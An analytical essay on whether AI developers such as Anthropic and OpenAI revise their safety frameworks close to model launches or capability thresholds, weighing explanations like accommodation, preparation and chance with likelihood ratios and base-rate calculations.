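# When AI developers revise their safety frameworks: timing relative to model launches and capability thresholds

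## What are safety frameworks, and when does a revision count as close to a launch or a threshold?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the protections it will put in place once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI later wrote their own. These commitments were voluntary, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, they have since served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

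Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, ends with a change log of nine versions, five of them from 2026. Some revisions in the industry have come shortly before a launch, which here means a model's first release outside the company, even if only to a few selected customers. Others have come as a model was nearing an ability that the framework treats as dangerous. People disagree about whether this timing means anything, partly because they measure different things.

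### The conditional rule

The core of a safety framework is a rule that if a model reaches capability X, safeguards Y must be in place before training continues or the model is released. X is the capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May 2025 to February 2026, defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards leave meaningfully more risk and stronger ones become necessary. This rule lets a company put off expensive protections while its models are too weak to need them, in exchange for a promise about what it will do later.

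Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both have a threshold in some form for helping novices make biological weapons. A model reaches Anthropic's 2025 version if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The baseline is what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for biological and chemical weapons, labelled "High", with the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

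In rough outline, Anthropic's version of the rule at the time required staff to check first whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had tested in full. If it was, they ran comprehensive tests on a version without the safety training, so that refusals could not hide its capabilities. The company then had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. That meant meeting a deployment standard against persistent attempts at misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by criminals and other non-state attackers. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If it could not do that, it had to withdraw the model. It also had to pause training of any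 equally capable model until the security standard was in place.

Under this procedure, the date of a threshold crossing is the date the company decides that a model has crossed it. The company may decide this because the model has the ability or merely because nobody can show that it lacks it, so the ability may have been there for some time or may not be there at all. Anthropic warned in a footnote that there might be a substantial period in which a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule the risk out. A similar problem arose in February 2026 with a different threshold, on automating AI research. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

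The strictness of the rule has also varied. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original RSP included a commitment to pause if adequate protections were not ready before the next level. The 2026 version separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The novice weapons threshold is mostly unaffected, because Anthropic itself plans to keep or improve its existing protections. For more advanced abilities, the "then" half of the rule is now less binding.

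### Who decides, and who may amend

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (a staff member in charge of the policy) decided whether a model could be cleared. They informed the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. The same two people proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved in consultation with the trust. Anthropic kept this process for changing the policy in 2026.

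OpenAI's arrangement is similar. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, because the framework does not allow the group to "filibuster".

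Each company therefore decides when the rules it must follow apply and what they require. If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company can finish the safeguards, hold the model back, or rewrite the requirement. Neither framework lets an outsider veto a rewrite.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in his own name in *responsible scaling policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He grants that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The 2025 text does include the warning in a footnote, where Anthropic says it might lower its protections if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk. OpenAI reserved a similar right,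 provided its safeguards stayed more protective than the competitor's.

There is a decent case for letting developers amend their safety frameworks. OpenAI called its own first thresholds speculative, and a rule written before anyone has seen the model it governs will probably be wrong somewhere. The developer also knows the most about where it is wrong. But outsiders have difficulty telling an honest correction from a convenient one, because the same developer writes both and they result in the same sort of document.

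### Two distances in time

When people say a company changed its framework "just before" something, they may mean a model launch or the crossing of a capability threshold. A revision can be close to one and far from the other.

The time between a revision and the next launch is easy to measure, because companies announce launches and usually date their revisions. It is much harder to measure the time between a revision and a model crossing a capability threshold. Outsiders often learn of a crossing only from the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model, and the company may have known for weeks by then.

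Suppose a developer finishes testing a model on 10 March and concludes that it cannot rule out the novice weapons threshold. It revises its framework on 12 March and launches the model on 20 April. Outsiders will count 39 days between revision and launch and may not find the gap suspicious, but the interval that matters for judging the company's motives is the two days between the test result and the revision. Conversely, a company might revise its framework the day before releasing a small model that is nowhere near any threshold. That timing would look far more suspicious than it should.

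Sometimes a developer publicly announces that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its model Astra as having met the Critical threshold for cyberattack abilities and described the stronger safeguards it was preparing for release. It had earlier announced that Astra might reach that level. Even in this case, the crossing could be dated to either the warning or the designation, so someone could choose the date that makes the time between the crossing and a framework revision look shorter or longer.

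There can be a gap between when a model crosses a threshold and when it launches, because thresholds can apply while the model is still in development. One reason they apply this early is that attackers can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, even if the company never sells access to the model. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the High level therefore needs security controls during development, though safeguards against misuse can wait until deployment. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Anthropic's rule on pausing training was similar, in that whether training could continue depended only on the security standard.

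Internal use is another reason, since staff may give a model access to code and computers long before customers see it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model advances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment. The company's current rules also require it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed.

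A model may cross a capability threshold without being launched. OpenAI reports holding back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If a company revised its framework because of a model it then kept in-house, a list of revisions and launches would not show what prompted the revision.

Companies also plan some revisions to fall close to threshold crossings. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified the safeguards. Anthropic promised to add any further thresholds it needed while upgrading a model's protections.

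Neither framework sets a number of days that counts as "close". For launches, a window of days or a few weeks before the release is a workable convention if the analyst picks it before looking at the cases. For thresholds, I think evidence is a better measure than a count of days. A revision should count as close if the company, when it decided on the change, already had evidence that a particular model had reached the threshold or that this would be hard to rule out.

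### Four dates for one revision

The timing of a revision is hard to define because it has at least four dates: when the company decides on it, publishes it, and puts it into effect, and when outsiders notice what it changed.

The date on which a developer decided to make a revision bears most directly on motive, but it is the date outsiders are least likely to learn. Change logs generally record the effective date, which doesn't show when the text was settled. A long rewrite that takes effect in the week of a launch may have been settled months earlier, or its last clause may have been added the night before.

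A revision may be published on the day it takes effect or on a different day. In 2025 Anthropic committed to updating the public text before any change took effect. The July 2026 version allows publication on the effective date, so there may be no advance notice. Internal and public release dates can also differ. In February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff a new policy on reporting breaches of the RSP, and it posted the policy publicly on 24 March, at least three weeks later.

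Some revisions are easy to miss. Anthropic's 2025 change to its security standard, for example, amended a footnote. A redline, a copy with every change marked, makes such edits easier to find, and some laws now require developers to publish changes. Readers can also learn of a revision before there is a text to read. On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had neared the critical cyber threshold.

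### Tightening, loosening, clarifying, restructuring

The direction of a revision matters because its timing looks worse when the change makes the requirements easier for the company to meet. A tightening adds a requirement or makes one stricter, and a loosening removes or weakens one. A clarification settles what an existing requirement meant. A restructuring changes how the document is organised or what its terms refer to. It can leave the requirements unchanged, or it can make it very hard to tell whether they changed.

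A single revision can do all of this, because one document contains the thresholds, safeguards, testing schedule and governance rules. Anthropic's version 2.0, published in October 2024, is an example. It tightened the framework by adding a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. It also loosened the framework by dropping a commitment to protect models at the lower safety level against certain attacks, including distillation (training a copy on a model's outputs). It specified which attackers the higher security standard covered, and it restructured the scheme so that "AI Safety Level", which had previously also applied to models, now meant only a set of safeguards.

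Even a change to a single sentence of the text can be hard to classify. The earlier policy called for evaluations every three months, and Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent ones three days late. The new version clarified how to measure the interval but also lengthened it to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be right, but the change also made it easier to meet a requirement the company had just missed.

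The same version turned a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. Anthropic said the abilities it had first described did not warrant those safeguards. Whether the change counts as a correction or a loosening depends on whether one agrees. Either way, its timing has to be examined separately, because labeling version 2.0 as a whole "tightened" or "loosened" would hide it.

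## What could explain a revision just before a launch or a threshold crossing?

Even when a revision is known to have loosened a framework, its timing has five main possible explanations. The developer may have changed a requirement because the coming model or its safeguards would not have met it (accommodation), or because an approaching model made it necessary to get the rules right (preparation). Pre-release testing may have led to both the revision and the launch. A legal deadline may have set the revision's date, or the revision and launch may have fallen close together by chance.

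All five explanations are compatible with a revision published a week before a launch. To choose between them, an outsider needs other evidence, such as which clause changed and whether the safeguards met the old wording.

### Accommodation

A safety framework can delay a release or stop training only when a model nears a threshold. If a company ever weakens its framework to avoid this, it will most likely do so at that point, and it only has to edit the document. Developers also have a market incentive to weaken their standards when a rival does, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance.

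Some of the best testimony about this pressure comes from Karnofsky, who defends revisions. He writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that declaring a model over Anthropic's next thresholds for biological weapons or automated research could have been extremely damaging to the company, because the old policy would then have required it to pause or slow down alone. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked these abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. But the same pressure presumably applies when a company reconsiders the requirement, since changing either the finding or the requirement could avoid the pause.

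Karnofsky also predicts that a company that adopted such a commitment only to look good would probably drop it "at the point where it would clearly bite", which would be pure accommodation.

Critics think the problem is more general. In the discussion under *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. On this view, a pause always depended on whether the leadership thought it was a good idea. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the same rewrite, reports that many observers now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

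These arguments about incentives apply to every developer at every threshold. They make accommodation plausible whenever a requirement is about to become burdensome, but they can't show that it was the reason for a particular revision.

### Preparation

The argument for preparation is that nobody knows enough to write good rules early. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a policy research institute, pointed out that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades, and that waiting for it could mean tolerating high levels of risk. As a partial solution, it proposed that companies release fairly vague if-then commitments early, mark them as preliminary, and then revise them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept of these safety policies in 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it similarly expects developers to update their policies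 as they understand the risks better and refine their tests.

If a developer leaves parts of its safety framework vague, it has to fill in the details later, and the natural time to do that is when a capable model is approaching. Much earlier, it knows too little about what the model will be like, and if it waits much longer, staff will already be trying to apply a rule that nobody can interpret. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the announcement of its February rewrite, describes how the company had defined its first safety levels in detail and intentionally left the higher ones largely undefined until it better understood the models they would cover.

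A developer that wants to base its rules on evidence may still be revising them when the next model is ready, because evidence about risk can be unclear and slow to gather. Anthropic reports that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with people could provide better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

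Karnofsky explains why Anthropic didn't wait until the last possible moment to revise, in case the more ambitious safeguards worked out. He says the old text was distorting the company's risk assessments every day and the new reporting practices needed time to mature. He also thinks a last-minute change would have sent other developers a worse signal than a principled revision. He had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, a year before it took effect. This is a good argument for revising early, but it also implies that a change made a few days before a rule applies is late, even if the developer made it to prepare.

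A developer preparing for more advanced models may loosen its rules if it finds that a requirement will be impossible to meet when it takes effect. Anthropic argues that some of its old requirements for such models might be impossible for one company to meet. For example, it cites an assessment by the research organisation RAND that the highest of RAND's security levels, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible".

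People disagree about how far such a correction may go. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post thought readers had understandably expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove if-then commitments entirely. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically, and that he would never have agreed to a policy that could change only in its details.

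Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) object to the practice of leaving the details until later. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that developers should specify safeguards in advance, because outsiders cannot assess a plan that does not yet exist. They may well be right that developers should prepare earlier, but a company that fills in the details late may still be preparing, even if it is doing so badly.

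### Shared cause, legal deadlines and chance

Before a release, staff have to apply the framework to a specific model, and they read it more closely than at any other time. They may find that a term has two meanings or that no available test can measure what the framework requires. The same work then leads to both a release decision and a list of repairs to the framework. In this case the launch didn't cause the revision, and the company would have had reason to make the repairs even if it had cancelled the launch.

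Anthropic's account of its first year under the policy contains some plausible examples. Anthropic explains on its policy updates page that it replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with ones it considered stronger, then noticed that the policy could be read as requiring a revision of the text as well. The policy also mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer, a margin meant to cover further growth in the models. Anthropic's tests in another area were not designed to establish this buffer because its methods couldn't predict that far with confidence. The October 2024 version resolved the ambiguity and noted the problem with the buffer. Developers have since had more occasions to discover such problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several of them announced that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out a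 threshold crossing.

Legal deadlines are a simpler explanation. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how twelve developers revised their frameworks, notes that California's duties on frontier developers took effect on 1 January 2026 and that the European Union's code of practice asks signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. An annual review that happens to fall in a month with many releases will look like a response to one of them. The best sign of a legal cause would be several developers making similar changes around the same date, regardless of their upcoming releases.

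Legal deadlines can also lead developers to loosen their frameworks. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, who note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer might therefore want to remove doubtful promises before the duty to comply begins. But a developer can put its legal obligations in a separate document, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu found that this document's change log listed four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Because Anthropic has this separate document, the law is a weaker explanation for changes to its main policy.

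The remaining explanation is chance. A developer that revises its framework several times a year and releases models every few weeks will sometimes do both in the same fortnight, and anyone who knows the two frequencies can calculate how often to expect this. Coincidences look more common than they are because outsiders read a framework most closely when a launch is in the news, so they are more likely to find edits made around then. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers had replaced a framework file with changed text under the same address or version label, including two with material changes. Anyone working from the labelled versions alone would have missed all nine.

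If the timing is a coincidence, revisions made just before a launch or threshold crossing should resemble the developer's other revisions. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and found that developers had weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, or 75%. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to about 48%. Since developers usually weaken, remove or relocate the existing commitments they change, whether or not a launch is near, a loosening just before a release is less surprising than it sounds.

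### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they predict about a revision beyond its date. The entries in the table follow from the logic of each explanation, but nobody has checked them against a set of revisions whose motives are known.

| Evidence | Accommodation | Preparation | Shared cause | Legal calendar | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | Looser | More specific or stricter; looser if the old rule proved unworkable | Mixed, with many clarifications | Towards the wording of the law; sometimes looser | The developer's usual mix |
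| Is the changed clause the one the coming model triggers? | Yes | Yes | Often, along with other clauses used in testing | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence |
| Did the safeguards meet the old text? | No, or doubtful | Yes, or the text was too vague to tell | Usually, apart from defects found in testing | No particular link | No particular link |
| Notice before the change applied | Little | Weeks or months | Short, because testing ends close to launch | Foreseeable from the deadline | The developer's usual practice |
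| Did the developer flag the change? | Vaguely or not at all | Yes, with reasons | Yes, as a lesson from testing | Yes, with reference to the law | The developer's usual practice |
| Did the change outlast the launch? | While later models need it; more loosening may follow | Yes, until new evidence or the next threshold | Until testing exposes another problem | Until the law changes | As long as any other change |

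The second row helps to rule out chance and the legal calendar, which would only occasionally lead to a change in the clause that is about to apply. It doesn't help with the hardest comparison, between accommodation and preparation, because a company that wants to escape a rule and a company that wants to get it right both have reason to change that clause.

The best evidence of whether a developer changed its framework to fit its safeguards is whether those safeguards met the old text. If they clearly did, the developer had no need to make such a change. If they clearly didn't but do meet the new text, that explanation is very hard to rule out. This is also the hardest fact for outsiders to establish, because the developer tests its own safeguards and decides how much to publish.

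The amount of notice is easier to observe. A company that publishes a change months ahead gives critics time to object before the rule applies, which it would be unlikely to do if it hoped to avoid scrutiny. Short notice is less informative, because a developer can discover a genuine defect late in testing. The last row takes longer to assess. If a company relaxes a requirement for one model and restores it when its safeguards catch up, that suggests the change was made to accommodate the launch. A relaxation that lasts through several launches is consistent with almost any explanation.

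Zhu provides some data on the fifth row, having checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. On a strict reading, they would not learn this for 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. On a lenient reading, which gives developers credit for naming the general class of a change, the share of all material changes that went unidentified falls from 64% to 30%.

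Zhu considers two mechanisms from the sociology of organisations. In structural secrecy, specialised staff record the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. This would explain patchy change logs, but not why the logs omit weakenings more often than strengthenings. Decoupling, where an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does, fits the pattern better. Even so, Zhu does not infer intent, because the people who write change logs may just be enthusiastic about the new parts. The figures also need some caution because Zhu was the only human coder. When two language models recoded a sample, their agreement with him on what developers had announced was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, although the overall rates changed by only a few points.

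### How much should the date change anyone's mind?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The probabilities in the following example are illustrative, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

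Suppose an analyst starts with even odds between accommodation and preparation, then learns that a revision came within 14 days of a launch. She estimates that this timing had a probability of 0.5 under accommodation and 0.4 under preparation. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, which raises her probability of accommodation from 50% to about 56%. The date is weak evidence because a company preparing for a model would also revise around that time.

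She then learns that the revision loosened the very clause that was about to bind. She gives this a probability of 0.6 under accommodation and 0.1 under preparation, a ratio of 6. If the two observations are independent, she can multiply the ratios:

1.25 × 6 = 7.5, so the odds are 7.5 to 1, or about 88%.

Most of this confidence depends on the 0.1, her guess at how often a company that is honestly preparing would loosen that clause. If she raises it to 0.3, the second ratio falls to 2, the combined odds fall to 2.5 to 1, and her confidence drops to about 71%. Much of the disagreement about timing is about this number. Someone persuaded by Karnofsky that early frameworks contained requirements no company could meet should pick 0.3 or more, while someone who expected developers to adjust their safeguards and keep their promises will stay near 0.1. Zhu's finding that changed commitments usually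 get weaker is a reason to go higher, although it covers all changed commitments, not just those about to apply.

The assumption of independence is also weak. A clause that is "about to bind" is by definition close to a launch or a threshold crossing, so the second observation already includes most of the information in the first. If the analyst leaves out the date, she gets 6 to 1 (86%) with the lower guess and 2 to 1 (67%) with the higher one, so including the date adds only a few percentage points.

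The result also depends on her starting point. If she had first thought preparation four times as likely as accommodation, the same evidence would have brought her to about 65% with the lower guess and 38% with the higher one. All these percentages depend on the assumption that one of the two explanations is correct. If she also gives some probability to testing, legal deadlines or chance, the probabilities of both explanations must fall.

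The same method shows why a quiet change is weaker evidence of accommodation than it seems. If developers fail to flag 90% of the loosenings they make for accommodation, and 70% of the others, in line with Zhu's average, an unflagged loosening would favour accommodation by a ratio of only about 1.3. A clearly flagged one would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 3 against accommodation.

### More than one explanation can be true

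Accommodation and preparation can both explain a single revision, although the calculation treats them as alternatives. In the simplest case, they explain different clauses, as when a company tightens its testing rules for one reason and relaxes a security requirement for another. Both can also explain the same clause.

Suppose a framework requires safeguards to block every dangerous answer in a test. The company's new safeguards block 97%, and its engineers realise that no known system could reach 100%. The company lowers the requirement to 95% and launches the model. The revision is preparation, because the old requirement was unworkable, but it is also accommodation, because the new safeguards would have failed that requirement. It is more useful to ask which reason was decisive, meaning whether the company would have made the same change if its safeguards had blocked everything. It probably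 wouldn't have, because nobody would have reread the clause.

Nobody in this example acted in bad faith. The engineers examined a rule because it was in their way, found a real defect, and fixed it. But people rarely examine rules they can easily meet, including those that are too lax. So a company could make many corrections, each defensible, and still end up with a much weaker framework. This would fit the pattern Zhu found, although counting changes cannot show what caused them.

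A developer can even defend accommodation openly, as a matter of principle. Karnofsky thinks companies should aim for the most risk reduction they can get "per unit of business pain". A developer that agreed might publicly drop a requirement it judged would delay its next model for little benefit. Whether that decision was right would depend on how much protection the requirement gave.

GovAI's analysis finds both kinds of reason in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. The rewrite removed the burden that created the pressure Karnofsky described, as one would expect from accommodation. But it also kept the existing safeguards and came with a public explanation. GovAI was concerned about the loss of the pause commitment, but preferred that Anthropic be honest about its constraints rather than make a promise it was unlikely to keep.

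Outsiders look at when a framework was revised largely because dates are among the few things they can check. Karnofsky would like people to set motives aside and judge a change on its merits. A good rule is no worse for being convenient for the developer, but outsiders can seldom judge the merits without information that only the developer has.

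## How often would a revision fall near a launch by chance?

By November 2026 Anthropic had revised its framework eight times, and four of those revisions took effect in the 14 days before a major launch. The number expected by chance depends on how often Anthropic launches models. If a company launched one every two weeks, all of its revisions would fall shortly before a launch. If Anthropic's revision dates were unrelated to its launches, about three of the eight revisions would be expected to fall in that 14-day window, and four or more would do so about 30% of the time.

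### The dates

In this count, a major launch is any release of a new or upgraded model, except models from the developer's smallest and cheapest line (Haiku at Anthropic, the mini and nano models at OpenAI). Models released on the same day count as one launch.

| Revision | Date | Days since previous major launch | Days until next major launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 117 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 7 (upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
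| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 35 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 52 (Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) |
| OpenAI, second version | 15 April 2025 | 1 (GPT-4.1) | 1 (o3) |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 79 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 8 (Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 7 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 42 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 44 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 5 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
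| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 13 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 29 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 40 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 8 (Claude Sonnet 5) | 16 (Claude Opus 5) |

Anthropic's dates are the effective dates in its change log, and OpenAI's date is the day it published the new text. Anthropic seems not to have made a ninth revision by mid-November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on the company's policy page later than its August risk report.

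The table omits Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI because the rule is hard to apply to some of them. Google, for instance, released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental version in March 2025, updated the preview in May and June, and then made the model generally available. That could count as one launch or several, and the choice would change the base rate a lot. The table also omits the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

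Even OpenAI's single row depends on the rule for which launches count as major. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the frontier releases for which OpenAI had published safety findings. The list ends with GPT-4.5 and omits GPT-4.1, which was released the day before the revision. If GPT-4.1 is not counted, the previous major launch was 47 days before the revision instead of one. The next launch was one day after the revision in either case.

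One revision is too few to test whether the timing was chance. If OpenAI makes ten major launches a year, a revision timed independently of launches has about a 2.7% chance of falling on the day before one. That figure would be a fair measure only if someone had picked this revision without knowing its date, and people discuss it partly because it fell the day before a launch.

Anthropic has enough revisions for a calculation, though barely. These are its major launches up to the start of September 2026:

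| Year | Major launches |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3 (4 March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June), upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22 October) |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November) |
| 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Sonnet 4.6 (17 February), Mythos Preview (7 April), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September) |

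The last three dates are printed on the models' system cards. The dates for 2024, 2025 and Opus 4.7 are those commonly given for Anthropic's announcements.

### The calculation for Anthropic

If Anthropic chose its revision dates without regard to launches, the probability that a given revision falls within k days before a launch would be p, the share of all days that fall in such a window.

The period runs from 1 January 2024 to 31 August 2026 (974 days). It stops there because Anthropic (2026) gives the release date of its next Sonnet model only as "September 2026". Extending the period to the end of October would change each share by at most about two percentage points.

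With k = 14, the 14 days before each of the 17 launches add up to 238 days. Three pairs of launches were less than 14 days apart, so 9 days are counted twice, leaving 229 distinct days. Then p = 229 / 974, or 23.5%, and among eight revisions we would expect 8 × 0.235 = 1.9 hits by chance.

Anthropic had four. The probability of at least m hits in n revisions is a binomial sum:

P(at least m) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from m to n

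C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i revisions out of n. It is easier here to add up the probabilities of zero, one, two and three hits and subtract them from 1:

1 − (0.117 + 0.288 + 0.310 + 0.191) = 0.094

If the revision dates were unrelated to the launch dates, four or more hits would occur about 9% of the time. That would be mildly suspicious, but the calculation wrongly uses the same 23.5% chance of a hit for every revision, even though Anthropic launched models far more often in 2026 than before. Five of the eight revisions date from 2026, when a revision was much more likely to land near a launch, whatever the reason for it.

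The same calculation for 2026 alone covers 243 days and nine launches. In that period, 48% of days were within 14 days before a launch, and 81% were within 30. The last three rows of the table below combine the two periods and use the share from each revision's own period. For the three revisions of 2024 and 2025, that share is 15% for the 14-day window.

| Revisions | Window before launch | Share of days | Expected hits | Actual hits | Probability of at least that many |
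|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, one share | 7 days | 12.2% | 1.0 | 3 | 6% |
| | 14 days | 23.5% | 1.9 | 4 | 9% |
| | 30 days | 45.0% | 3.6 | 6 | 9% |
| Five from 2026 | 7 days | 25.9% | 1.3 | 2 | 39% |
| | 14 days | 48.1% | 2.4 | 2 | 79% |
| | 30 days | 81.5% | 4.1 | 4 | 77% |
| All eight, each with its own period's share | 7 days | 7.7% or 25.9% | 1.5 | 3 | 18% |
| | 14 days | 15.3% or 48.1% | 2.9 | 4 | 30% |
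| | 30 days | 32.8% or 81.5% | 5.1 | 6 | 36% |

The combined rows are the fairest comparison, and they give little reason to think that Anthropic's revisions cluster before launches. The 2026 revisions appear consistent with chance. At 14 days, the small excess comes entirely from the earlier years, when two of three revisions were hits (October 2024 and May 2025). Chance would produce at least two hits in three about 6% of the time, but the sample is only three revisions.

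These percentages are the probability of the dates if chance is the explanation, not the probability that chance is the explanation.

Accommodation, in which a company revises its policy to clear the way for its next model, predicts revisions before a launch but gives no reason for them to follow one. Yet three of the eight revisions took effect within 14 days after a launch, in February, April and July 2026. Seven of the eight took effect within 14 days before or after a launch, compared with 4.6 expected by chance, and chance would produce at least seven about 6% of the time. If the pattern is real, it fits a shared cause better than accommodation, since the same staff test models and maintain the policy. But the choice to count both sides of a launch was made after seeing the dates, so the result is weaker evidence than the 6% suggests.

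Most launches in the table (11 of 17) had no revision in the preceding 14 days. The same was true of the launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November. The framework had not changed for four months by then.

The base rate for future revisions may be quite different. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. A long pause would leave fewer days that fall shortly before a launch. But if Anthropic revises its framework as a condition of ending the pause, the revision will be close to a launch by design.

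### Too few cases to find a real pattern

Eight revisions may be too few to reveal even a fairly strong tendency to revise near launches, so a result that looks like chance doesn't show that Anthropic ignores its launch schedule. For the 2026 revisions, 48% of days fall within the 14-day window, so there is a 17% probability that at least four of the five revisions would fall within it by chance. Only five out of five would have a probability below the conventional 5% level.

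If Anthropic had flipped a coin for each revision that year and, on heads, deliberately placed it in the last 14 days before a launch, each revision would have had a 74% chance of being a hit. All five would have been hits only 22% of the time, so an analyst using the 5% level would have missed the manipulation in the other 78% of cases. To have an 80% chance of catching it, the analyst would need roughly 20 to 25 revisions, which would take about three years at the 2026 rate.

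Pooling several developers would add cases, but each developer needs its own base rate, and some log their revisions better than others. The binomial sum also assumes that revisions are independent, but they often aren't. Version 3.1, for example, clarified wording that readers had questioned in version 3.0, so its date depended partly on when 3.0 came out.

### Choosing the window and the rule afterwards

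The result is also easy to change by adjusting the definitions, even with good intentions. Someone who had already seen the dates might propose an eight-day window, which is just wide enough to include the May 2025 revision. All four hits remain, but only 14% of days now count as near a launch. With a single share of days for the whole period, the probability falls from 9% to 1.7%. A critic could report that correctly calculated figure, but it would be misleading because nobody would have picked eight days in advance.

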